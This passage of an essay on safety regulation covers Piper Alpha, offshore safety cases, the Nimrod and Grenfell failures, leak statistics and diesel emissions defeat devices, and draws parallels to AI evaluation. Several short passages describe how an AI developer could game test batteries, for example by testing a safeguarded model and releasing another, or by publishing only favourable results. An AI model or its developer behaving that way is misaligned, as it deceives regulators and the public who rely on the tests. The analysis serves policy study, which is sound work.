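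Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, and this fed the fire. Many of the crew stayed in the accommodation block, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. The disaster killed 167 men. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped into the sea.

Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found both visits "superficial to the point of being of little use" for judging how safe the platform was. The inspectors had missed obvious deficiencies. He blamed understaffing and poor guidance, but also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever assess how well a company managed safety.

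These two criticisms lead to different remedies. A competent inspector with a checklist could have found the blocked spray heads and asked why the fire pumps were on manual. Those failures call for more and better inspectors, whatever the law requires. But the permit system failed because it was badly managed. Occidental had a written procedure, and an inspector who confirmed that it existed would not have learned whether the night shift knew which permits were open. An accident that killed a worker in September 1987 had exposed the same weakness, and a court had fined the company for it. Managers still assumed the system was working because nobody reported any problems.

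Wakeham softened Cullen's verdict in the Commons, saying that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms". That is hard to reconcile with what Cullen wrote. The opposition spokesman, Frank Dobson, asked Wakeham to confirm that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, but did not say how many had worked in the field. A minister explained that a separate certifying authority was responsible for inspecting the platform's structural fire protection (Hansard, 1988).

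### Cullen's case against detailed rules

Cullen published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations. He argued that many of the offshore regulations had fallen behind the technology and imposed solutions where they should have set objectives. Even the guidance notes, which were supposed to leave companies some choice, discouraged alternatives. He feared that complying with the regulations had taken precedence over wider safety questions.

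He also argued that detailed rules are poorly suited to dangers that arise when several components interact. A regulation can specify a valve, a pump or a wall, but the Piper Alpha disaster also depended on a missed message between shifts, a change in what the platform processed, and the pipelines connecting it to neighbouring platforms. A rule about any one of these factors would not have dealt with their combination.

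In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) compared this kind of accident with a much simpler one. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, new legislation required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. This was a good prescriptive rule because the danger was much the same in every mine and the remedy was obvious. Major accidents in modern plants tend to involve several faults at once, and Cullen thought they were unlikely to recur in exactly the same way, so a law written in response to one may do little to prevent the next.

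The argument about interactions is better supported than the one about compliance, because it follows directly from the events of that night. Piper Alpha is a poor example of excessive concern with compliance. Occidental often failed to follow its own safety procedures, and a company too concerned with compliance would probably have at least kept its spray heads clear. Cullen may still have been right about the industry as a whole.

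A battery of AI tests could also miss interactions. It might test separately whether a model can find a weakness in a computer network, write convincing emails and run other programs, with a pass mark for each. The model could pass all three tests and still be dangerous to release if someone can combine those abilities.

Cullen wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. He said the regulator has to choose the right mix of prescriptive and goal-based rules, and that a detailed rule is appropriate when safety must be achieved in one particular way. His own recommendations included lifeboat places for 150% of the crew, smoke hoods giving at least ten minutes' protection, and standby vessels with at least two searchlights. The reforms also kept the requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which the government had introduced soon after the disaster. It specifies where the valves must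 go, and a company can't avoid fitting them by arguing that the cost is out of proportion to the risk. But Cullen did not recommend an immediate requirement for additional valves on the seabed, although the industry had at one stage expected one. Instead, operators would have to show that they had made adequate provision against the dangers of their pipelines.

### What the safety case regulations require

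The central reform was *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*. For each installation, the operator had to send HSE a safety case containing scale diagrams, the maximum number of people on board, details of any pipeline that could cause a major accident, and the performance standards the operator had set. It also had to set out the argument, described earlier, that the operator was controlling its major hazards. After November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

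Some companies objected to this last requirement. The equivalent regulations for onshore chemical plants required a report but not the regulator's acceptance of it. Barrell, who then ran HSE's offshore division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it would be inconsistent to require operators to demonstrate safety and then not decide whether they had. He also argued that isolation made offshore workers exceptionally vulnerable. He rejected the suggestion that everything should be open to negotiation case by case, and insisted on some minimum standards for acceptance. Even at the start, the goal-based regime had fixed criteria that a safety case had to meet.

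HSE received 216 safety cases by the first deadline in November 1993. According to Allison, progress was slow until each operator agreed to submit one example first, so that HSE could settle the general issues before assessing the rest. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reported that operators completed the change on time.

Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to revise its safety case as often as necessary, get HSE's acceptance for any material revision, and resubmit the whole document every three years. The operator could write many of its own rules, but it had to follow the procedures in its safety case and could be prosecuted if it did not. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

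HSE replaced the regulations in 2005 because operators increasingly found them bureaucratic and each round of resubmission seemed to achieve less than the one before. CMS's *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* (2006) lists the changes. A safety case now lasts for the life of the installation, but the operator must review it thoroughly every five years, or whenever HSE asks. HSE must still accept material changes, and it can now suspend a safety case if the operator's revision is unacceptable. Operators no longer need HSE to accept the design of a new platform, but they must notify HSE early and take account of its comments. They must also summarise how they consulted their workers' safety representatives.

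*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* require an operator to submit the safety case at least six months before production begins. They also provide for independent, competent people to examine the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident. Examiners can't check work they were responsible for if that might compromise their objectivity.

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 led the European Union to pass a directive on offshore safety. The barrister Richard Lissack says the directive matches the British regulations but is more detailed and more onerous. Britain implemented it in July 2015 through the latest version of its regulations, which applies to the open sea, and kept the 2005 version for internal waters. Safety cases must now cover major environmental damage as well as deaths and injuries, and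 each company needs a corporate policy for preventing major accidents. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* still require the operator to revise its safety case when appropriate and when the regulator tells it to.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in management after 1988 was due to these regulations. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that Aberdeen University's research company surveyed 21 companies with duties under the regulations. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report, and some managers thought the shock of the disaster had changed the industry most.

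Offshore safety also got a new regulator. HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. The government planned to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. Nobody knows how well the old rules would have worked with that many inspectors.

### How companies have used the discretion

A goal-based regime leaves more decisions to companies, so its results depend on how seriously they take safety. Charles Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, argued that the safety culture that began with Cullen's report was proving hard to establish. He cited a government inspection that found serious maintenance problems on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Some of his sources said that eleven important safety valves had failed to work properly when the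 platform shut down.

A few bad valves are weak evidence against goal-based regulation, since Piper Alpha was also badly maintained under the older rules. But HSE later found similar problems on a larger scale when it inspected the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on about 100 installations. According to Paterson's summary of the results, which HSE published in 2007, the main structures and the equipment containing oil and gas were reasonably well controlled, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. Standards varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company, and companies struggled to track equipment that was faulty or overdue for maintenance. HSE thought senior managers did not adequately understand how running with degraded equipment affected the balance between safety and financial risk.

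All of these platforms needed accepted safety cases. Cullen said a safety case should be a "living document", but the valves it describes can corrode without anyone updating it. Paterson concluded that the fault lay in how companies and HSE were implementing the regime, not in the regime itself, and that the regulator's job is to notice what the industry is failing to see. That is a fair defence, but it means that giving companies discretion is safe only if someone with enough expertise and authority keeps checking how they use it.

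The documents have also grown. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, count 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version. Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants, describe safety cases of more than 800 pages that most offshore workers never read. Regulators have published nineteen templates and guides for the specialists who assess different parts of the document, and each specialist looks for details relevant to their own field. A document about preventing explosions may therefore have to include information about washbasins and room temperatures. Thompson and Taylor report a growing perception that companies now treat the process as ticking boxes. They offer no measurements to support this, but their explanation is plausible. Companies that need a regulator's acceptance will learn what its assessors look for, even if the law sets only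 a goal.

### Nimrod and paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case, that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, involved no fixed checklist from a regulator. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years when, on 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. It attributed the danger to the combination of the original duct, an extension engineers added about 1979, and refuelling equipment they installed permanently in 1989.

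The Ministry of Defence had recently had a chance to find this danger. Between 2001 and 2005, its Nimrod project team commissioned a safety case from BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and hired the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. BAE Systems was supposed to identify the hazards, assess each one and show that it was under control. When it handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning they needed further work, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning it had not assigned them a risk level. Haddon-Cave found that the company presented the task as complete and deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.

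The customer did not read the reports carefully enough to find this out, and QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, and classed one of them, the risk of fire around the hot-air duct, as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

Haddon-Cave blamed the assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The safety case then documented what they already believed. He called the result "paper safety", in which people produce a document instead of reducing the danger. The Nimrod documents were long and technical, and outside contractors had written them with too little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The documents' length made the missing analysis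 harder to notice.

This weakens a common argument for safety cases, which is that they make a company think about its own risks. A company can pay someone else to write the document, start from the conclusion it wants, and never think the risks through. It can also tune a safety case to the expectations of the people who will approve it, just as it can tune a product to a test.

Unlike an offshore safety case, the Nimrod case did not need a separate regulator's acceptance, because the ministry that operated the aircraft also judged whether it was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, proportionate and written largely by the organisation that faced the risk. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of reasons for confidence. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which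 the government set up in 2010. An independent reviewer may still miss things, but is less likely to overlook that two fifths of the hazards are still open, as they were in the Nimrod case.

### Grenfell Tower and its fire tests

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, builders covered it in insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread to the panels and up the outside of the building, and 72 people died.

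The building regulations on external walls were goal-based. They required the walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position. Official guidance, Approved Document B, suggested ways of doing this, but following it did not guarantee compliance. The first report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, found in 2019 that the tower's walls had not met the requirement.

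The inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that the construction industry widely treated the guidance as if it were the law. Designers looked for a product with the right classification and did not ask how the whole wall would behave in a fire. The guidance was also defective because it allowed the outer surface of a tall building to be rated Class 0, a rating based on small-scale tests that mostly measured how flame affected a surface. A panel could get this rating because of its thin aluminium skin, whatever was inside. In a large-scale test that researchers ran for the government in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The government did not publish the results or tighten the guidance.

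The law set a broad goal, but the industry worked to a checklist. Nobody had to submit a safety case for the wall or explain why a small test of its surface was adequate evidence of how a fire would climb 24 storeys. A goal-based law can therefore end up with the weaknesses of a fixed test battery. Cullen had complained that offshore guidance notes were discouraging alternatives, and Grenfell shows that relying on guidance in this way can also lead an industry to accept something dangerous.

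Another test, BS 8414, was more realistic. A laboratory builds a section of the complete wall several metres high, lights a large fire at its base and measures the temperature at various points. The wall fails if, in the first 15 minutes, the temperature about five metres above the fire's opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds. In the terms used earlier, the requirement is that fire should not spread over the wall, the criterion is this temperature limit, and the test is the procedure of burning the wall section. Manufacturers knew the procedure and the limit in advance.

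Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed its first attempt at a fire test in early 2014. The wall for the second test, in May, had fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions, and it passed. The official test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers, with the complicity of the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test. The company then sold the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

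Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the tower's walls, sold its product as suitable for tall buildings in general on the basis of a test that one wall containing it had passed in 2005. Such a result applies only to the complete wall tested. Kingspan later changed the product, and walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. The inquiry found that the company kept using the 2005 result to sell it.

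Arconic, which made the aluminium panels, sold them in two forms. Builders could rivet flat panels to a wall or hang panels folded into a shallow box, called a cassette, as they did at Grenfell Tower. By 2005 the company had results showing that the cassettes were much more dangerous in a fire than the riveted panels. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this from the market.

Keeping the test procedure secret would not have prevented any of this, because the manufacturers decided what to build, which results to publish and how to describe them. The test itself was reasonably good, but it needed a representative specimen and a customer who wanted to know the result. In the summer of 2017, the government had laboratories test walls with the same kind of panels as Grenfell Tower's, and the walls failed within ten minutes.

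Grenfell is the closest of the three cases to AI test batteries, and it adds to the economists' debate about secrecy. An AI developer could submit a version of its model with extra safeguards and release one without them, much as Celotex tested a wall with extra boards. It could keep citing a pass after updating the model, or run several tests and publish only the most favourable result. Writing new questions each year would stop none of these practices. The regulator would also have to choose which version of the model is tested, check that it matches the one on sale, and see every result.

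The government has since used both prescriptive and goal-based regulation. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres, a prescriptive rule that, like the one after the Hartley Colliery disaster, deals with a danger everyone now understands. The Building Safety Act 2022 then introduced safety cases meant to identify other dangers in occupied high-rise blocks.

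### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are good at finding out how a disaster happened. Cullen traced the Piper Alpha leak to a missed message between shifts, and the Grenfell inquiry established what was in the test wall and who left it out of the test report. By law, a British public inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability, but it can establish what people did. Once an inquiry has shown that one manufacturer arranged a test in order to pass, a regulator would be unwise to assume that other firms with similar incentives will not do the same.

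Inquiries are much worse at showing how common a fault is, or whether it makes a disaster more likely, because they look only at places where a disaster happened. Suppose that 150 out of 200 platforms have a compliance mentality, and that it has no effect on safety. If one platform explodes, there is still a 75% chance that the inquiry will find a compliance mentality there. To learn whether it mattered, someone would also have to study the platforms that did not explode. HSE's maintenance inspections looked at platforms that had not had a disaster, but all were under the same regime, so the results could not show whether a different regime would have been better.

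Inquiries also tend to find fault with whatever regulation was in force. The Sea Gem inquiry called for detailed statutory rules, and the Piper Alpha inquiry recommended replacing most of them. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review then found that safety cases had strayed from their purpose. Each had good reasons for its criticism, but a disaster will eventually happen under any system that lasts long enough.

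Inquiries study disasters that happened, so they cannot show how many were prevented. Nobody counted the miners who escaped through a second shaft after 1864, for example. Paterson noted in 2011 that no major disaster had yet tested the offshore safety case regime, but this is weak evidence that the regime worked. The British sector had one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 24 years from 1964 to 1988. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of having no such disaster in the 18 years from 1993 to 2011 would have been e^(−18/24), or about 47%. Disasters are too rare to show whether the regime made platforms safer, so researchers have had to look at more frequent events, such as injuries and gas leaks.

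## What accident and leak statistics show about safety-case regulation

Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to count, and any of them can cause a disaster if it ignites, as on Piper Alpha. If safety cases make platforms safer, the number of leaks per platform should have fallen after Britain introduced them. It did fall, but showing that safety cases caused the fall is much harder.

### The fall in leaks after 1995

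Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp (2021), economists at Aberdeen University, studied these leaks in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* The official database they used lists 4,294 releases in the British sector between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor. They left out releases of substances such as diesel and lubricating oil. They combined three other databases to identify the installations that existed each year, and grouped these installations by age, type (fixed or mobile), water depth and part of the North Sea.

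For the years from 1995 to 2011, they estimated an equation of this form:

ln(leaks per installation) = *a* + *b* × year + adjustments for the group.

The adjustments stop a change in the mix of installations from looking like a change in safety. For example, installations between 10 and 15 years old had 38% more leaks than those under five, and installations in more than 100 metres of water had 70% more than those in shallower water. The number *b* measures the remaining trend. The estimate of e^*b* was 0.968, so leaks per installation fell by an average of 3.2% a year, or about 41% over the 16 years from 1995 to 2011. The paper also gives a figure of 21% for the whole period, but this appears to come from misreading a yearly fall of 0.21 leaks in an average group as a percentage.

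The 3.2% estimate is less certain than it looks because leak counts varied more than the model assumes. The researchers therefore also used a more flexible model, which gave a fall of 3.6% a year. They then added the price of oil, because companies may cut maintenance when prices are low or push production harder when prices are high. Finally, they added the amount of oil and gas produced.

| Added to the adjustments above | Yearly change, simpler model | Yearly change, more flexible model |
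|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.2% | −3.6% |
| Oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| Oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

Only the two figures in the first row are statistically significant, but the others don't rule out a real decline. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so the model can't reliably separate the effect of price from the effect of time, and its estimates become very imprecise.

The timing of the fall also makes it harder to credit the safety case. Acheampong and colleagues' year-by-year estimates put leaks per installation within about 8% of the 1995 level until 2004, 26% below it in 2006 and 42% below it in 2008. Their estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but this must be a fault in the data or the model, because the industry news site Energy Voice reported just over 100 leaks that year, down from a peak of more than 300 in 1994.

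The deadline for accepted safety cases passed in November 1995, but the rate of leaks barely changed for the next nine years. It then fell at about the time of HSE's maintenance inspections, whose poor results HSE published in 2007. Inspecting valves may have prevented more leaks than describing them in safety cases did, though the only evidence for this is the timing. Safety cases may also have had much of their effect before 1995, while companies were preparing their first submissions, and a study that begins in 1995 would miss that improvement.

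### Other reasons why leaks might have fallen

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. All British installations came under the regulations at about the same time, so none stayed under the old rules to be compared with the rest. Suppose that leaks per platform fell by 41% in Britain and by 35% in a country that kept its detailed rules. The safety case might then account for about six percentage points of the British fall. If leaks in the other country fell by 50%, the safety case might have slowed progress. The study also has no data from before the regulations, because the database starts in 1992.

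Energy Voice nevertheless attributed the 3.2% yearly fall to the safety case regime. The researchers were more careful in places, writing that the fall "coincides with" a period of vigorous enforcement, but they also concluded that it reflected companies' and the regulator's commitment to the regime's principles.

Better technology is one alternative explanation. Acheampong and colleagues treat technical progress as part of how the safety case works, since companies must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which obliges them to adopt improvements as they become affordable. But companies also have commercial reasons to buy better seals and detectors, because a leak can stop production. The researchers could not see how much each company invested in safety, which is confidential, or how HSE chose which installations to inspect.

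British production also peaked in 1999 and then declined, so less oil and gas was passing through the pipes. Leak counts also depend on what companies choose to report, especially when a leak is small. Major leaks are harder to overlook, and they fell from about 19 a year in 1997–98 to about 4 in 2011–12, while minor leaks rose and fell. The fall in major leaks is therefore the best evidence that platforms became safer, although it doesn't show why.

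Companies also spent a great deal on safety after Piper Alpha, much of it before the safety case regulations existed. HSE's interim evaluation of 1995 found that 19 companies spent £878 million on safety measures in response to the disaster between 1988 and 1992. More than half went on emergency shutdown valves for pipelines, which a prescriptive regulation of 1989 required. If those valves later kept small leaks from becoming large ones, that regulation deserves some of the credit.

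### What HSE's evaluation found

HSE began this evaluation early because its oversight commission did not want to wait until 1997 or later for results. By March 1995, when the evidence was collected, HSE had accepted only 89 of the 216 safety cases for existing installations. The evaluation consisted of five studies. Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers and studied the costs of compliance, while HSE examined its own assessment records and the companies' estimates of risk.

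The researchers estimated that the safety case regulations cost between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. The industry's total spending in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report was about twice that. Companies found it hard to separate the cost of the regulations from the rest of this spending, and many left out senior managers' time. They could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits, but all said there were others they could not measure, such as fewer accidents and less lost production.

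Between 1992 and 1995, the 19 companies spent or planned to spend £971 million: 80% on physical changes such as temporary refuges and gas detection, 14% on writing the safety cases, and 6% on improvements to management, training and similar internal work. Yet managers generally thought the changes in attitudes and management had done more for safety than the equipment. They may be right, since management improvements such as a better handover between shifts can cost very little, but the evaluation had no measure of accidents that could test their view.

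The 78 managers interviewed mostly favoured safety cases. They said the regulations made companies think more systematically about risk and spend money where it mattered most. They also complained about paperwork, and many feared that the supporting regulations and codes would bring back prescription. Drilling companies doubted that rules prompted by a fire on a production platform suited their rigs.

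The workforce survey drew 1,102 replies, mostly from workers waiting at heliports. More than 80% thought managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988, and 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But nearly a quarter believed a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote the safety case. Because many respondents misunderstood what a safety case was, their confidence is weak evidence that safety cases worked.

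HSE's study of its own assessments shows more directly what the regulator added. Its assessors had sent companies 588 formal notes about problems serious enough to threaten acceptance. In a sample of safety cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led to clearer explanations or more information. Some improvements were substantial. One floating platform had six mooring lines replaced, and the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE argued that companies also fixed problems before submitting anything because they expected scrutiny, an effect the notes would not show.

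The fifth study used the companies' own calculations for 13 installations. Across all 13, the companies expected four deaths a year before their planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These are predictions, and the starting figure looks high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same risk everywhere would mean 50 deaths a year, or as many as a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the companies overestimated the initial risk. As HSE pointed out, errors in such calculations tend to cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but only if they are similar both times. A company that wants its safety case accepted has a reason to be optimistic about its improvements.

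Offshore Engineer's *Progress after Piper* reports that 76% of the oil and gas professionals in a 2013 poll considered goal-setting regulation the most effective at improving safety. The consultancy that ran the poll was helping governments to write goal-setting laws, and the poll shows only which system people in the industry preferred.

### Britain, Norway and the United States

The Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, at a well operated by BP, killed 11 workers and released about 5 million barrels of oil. American offshore regulation consisted largely of detailed rules, and several observers suggested replacing them with something like the British safety case. Paterson thought the British system had lessons to offer but advised against copying it wholesale. The legal scholar Rena Steinzor was more hostile, suggesting that BP's long experience of safety cases in the North Sea might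 have contributed to its attitude to risk.

The US National Academies committee whose four types of rule appeared earlier compared the American, British and Norwegian systems in its full 2018 report and found that they had more in common than their labels suggest. Norway adopted goal-setting after the Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and Cullen used the Norwegian system as a model. But Norway and Britain both kept many detailed requirements, and their official guidance often refers companies to the same kind of technical standards that American regulations cite by name.

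The United States had been moving towards management-based duties before the blowout. Its regulator began encouraging companies to adopt safety management programmes in the mid-1990s, and in 2006 it proposed making them compulsory. It issued the final rule in October 2010, six months after the blowout, and kept the detailed rules in force.

Casualty figures are lower for Britain's offshore industry than for America's, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The American industry averaged nearly 4 deaths and 241 injuries a year from 2009 to 2016, while the British industry averaged 0.7 deaths and 40 severe injuries a year from 2007 to 2015. Only the American figures include helicopter crashes, which are much more common than blowouts. Deepwater Horizon accounts for more than a third of the American deaths.

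The two industries also differ greatly in size and layout. The United States had about 2,100 platforms and 60 mobile drilling rigs, while Britain had some 320 installations. The United States had about 1.8 deaths a year per thousand installations and Britain had 2.2, so the British advantage disappears on this measure. However, the comparison unfairly favors the United States, because many American platforms stand in shallow water and have a crew for only part of the day. Deaths per hour worked would be a better measure, but only if both countries counted the same accidents.

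The regulators also cannot be judged by how often they inspect. American regulators carried out more than 20,000 inspections in 2016. HSE planned only 135 in 2015, but each could involve a team of specialists for two or three days. Those visits and 92 investigations found more than 750 failures to comply, of which only 35 led to enforcement notices. HSE dealt with most of the others less formally. A low number of notices could mean that companies cooperate well or that the regulator is lenient.

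### Why rare catastrophes make regimes hard to compare

The National Academies committee also considered catastrophes too rare to show whether a regime works, and warned that a long period without one can mislead a regulator as easily as a single disaster can. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, President Obama said technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

Comparing two countries' records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one country has a disaster every 25 years on average, and another has a better regime that halves the risk. If disasters occur independently, there is a 53% chance that the safer country will have at least as many disasters as the other over 25 years. Their records would then fail to show that its regime was better.

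Regulators can get more data by counting near misses and other warning signs, such as leaks. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommended this as a way to monitor whether rules are working, but warned that these counts may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as legally binding targets. A platform could reduce its small leaks by tightening joints while its fire pumps remained broken. A target would also give companies a reason to report fewer leaks, which would make the data less reliable.

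An AI regulator would face both problems. Catastrophes caused by AI may be too rare to show whether safety cases or test batteries work better, so the regulator would need to count lesser incidents, such as users bypassing safeguards or models taking dangerous actions during testing. It should start counting before introducing a new regime. Britain's leak database began too late to show how offshore platforms had performed under its previous regime.

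The committee found that claims about the merits of different kinds of rule were "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research was lacking. It advised matching the rule to the problem and considering a combination of several kinds, as all three offshore regimes use. It also warned that management-based duties are likely to fall short if companies cannot analyse their own risks.

### A study with a comparison group

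Factory pollution offers better statistical evidence, because factories release chemicals every year and laws differ between American states. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review their processes and plan how to reduce toxic releases, without telling them what changes to make. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those covered by such laws with the rest. Plants under these laws reduced their releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

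This is stronger evidence than the offshore leak figures, because technical progress and national economic trends affected plants in both groups of states. However, states that chose to pass these laws may have differed in other ways, and the plants reported their own releases. Still, the study suggests that at least some compulsory planning is more than paperwork.

Bennear's study of planning laws is less informative about safety cases. A plant can measure the chemicals it releases and see whether its plan is working, whereas an oil company may go decades without learning that its plan for a major fire is inadequate. Bennear also compared having planning laws with having none, not with a fixed limit on releases. Her results suggest that making firms analyse their own risks can reduce harm, but not that it reduces harm more than a performance standard would. An AI regulator could get evidence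 on that question by requiring safety cases from some developers before others, or by requiring them for some models and only a test battery for the rest. It would then have to measure both groups with tests that neither had seen.

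## How firms have behaved when the test was known in advance

Tuning to a test is easier to study than the prevention of disasters, because researchers can compare results in the test with results outside it. They have done this for diesel engines, car crashes and city air. Results were usually worse outside the test, by anything from less than 2% to a factor of 40. But some tests that everyone knew in advance also made products much safer.

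### Diesel engines that passed in the laboratory

When diesel fuel burns at a high temperature with plenty of oxygen, the engine produces nitrogen oxides, which harm health and contribute to smog. The High Court judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026) describes a common remedy. A valve sends some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature and the amount of oxygen. This reduces nitrogen oxides, but the engine generally uses more fuel and makes more soot. A computer adjusts the valve from moment to moment, so a manufacturer can program the engine to run cleanly at some times and economically at others.

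American makers of truck engines faced this trade-off in the 1990s. As The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested each engine in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged the results. The engines passed, but after a truck had been on the road for a while, its computer allegedly changed the fuel mixture to make the engine more responsive, which increased emissions. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* quotes Margo Oge, an EPA official, as saying that emissions were fine in conditions similar to the test but that "otherwise NOx doubles or triples".

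According to EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement*, seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million of these engines. In October 1998 they agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend more than $1 billion in all. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the policy researcher Jennifer Nash, covers the case in detail. Their shorter account, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, puts the excess pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

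The manufacturers never admitted breaking the law, and Detroit Diesel denied the violations in its consent decree with EPA. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking blamed the agency's test, which dated from the era of mechanical fuel injection and had not kept up with electronic controls. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, objected that EPA had used a lawsuit to impose new rules without the usual public consultation. Caterpillar, one of the seven manufacturers, helped to fund their work, but the objection has some merit. If the manufacturers were right that they only had to pass the test, their trucks polluted heavily but legally, and the test was at fault.

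Volkswagen's case was much clearer. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had programmed nearly 11 million cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected when a test was under way, ran the engine cleanly, and switched to a dirtier mode afterwards. Coglianese and Nash report that the cars emitted more than 40 times the legal limit on the road, and that the deception lasted nearly seven years.

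EPA's own tests missed Volkswagen's cheating. It was discovered after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to drive two Volkswagens with measuring equipment on board. David Carder, who led the university team, had earlier belonged to a team that pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the 1998 truck settlement, and that work helped to expose Volkswagen.

The two cases also differ in what the firms paid. The 1998 penalty was about $64 per engine, or roughly $800 counting everything the manufacturers agreed to spend. Thomas Klier and Joshua Linn, economists writing in the magazine Resources, put Volkswagen's American settlement at $15.3 billion for about 475,000 cars, or about $32,000 per car. A manufacturer that relied on the truck case would have greatly underestimated the cost of being caught.

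The truck settlement changed the tests as well. According to DieselNet, most of the companies that signed it had to pass additional tests, including one with limits that apply across a wide range of speeds and loads. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required manufacturers to measure the exhaust of trucks in use, starting with 2007 models. Even after these changes, Local News Matters reports, Cummins, one of the seven manufacturers, agreed to pay $1.675 billion to resolve claims that some of its diesel engines contained defeat devices. This is the legal term for equipment or software that undermines emissions controls outside the test.

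### Where detection ends and tuning begins

An engineer can get a good test result without designing the car to detect the test, for instance by choosing settings that work best at the temperatures and speeds the test uses. Some cars have a "thermal window", a range of air temperatures in which the emissions controls work fully. If the laboratory is always within that range, the car will pass however much it pollutes in colder weather.

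London's High Court ruled on these practices in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. The law bans any design element that senses temperature, speed or a similar quantity to alter the emissions controls, if this makes them less effective in normal use. The owners alleged about 40 devices, but said that only about seven recognised the test. They argued that the rest were illegal simply because the controls worked well in the test and less well outside it.

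Cockerill thought both sides had taken extreme positions. The owners wanted emissions controls to work at anything from −15°C to 40°C more or less as they did in the test, with very narrow exceptions. On that reading, nearly every diesel car of the period would have been illegal. Some manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as a car passed the test.

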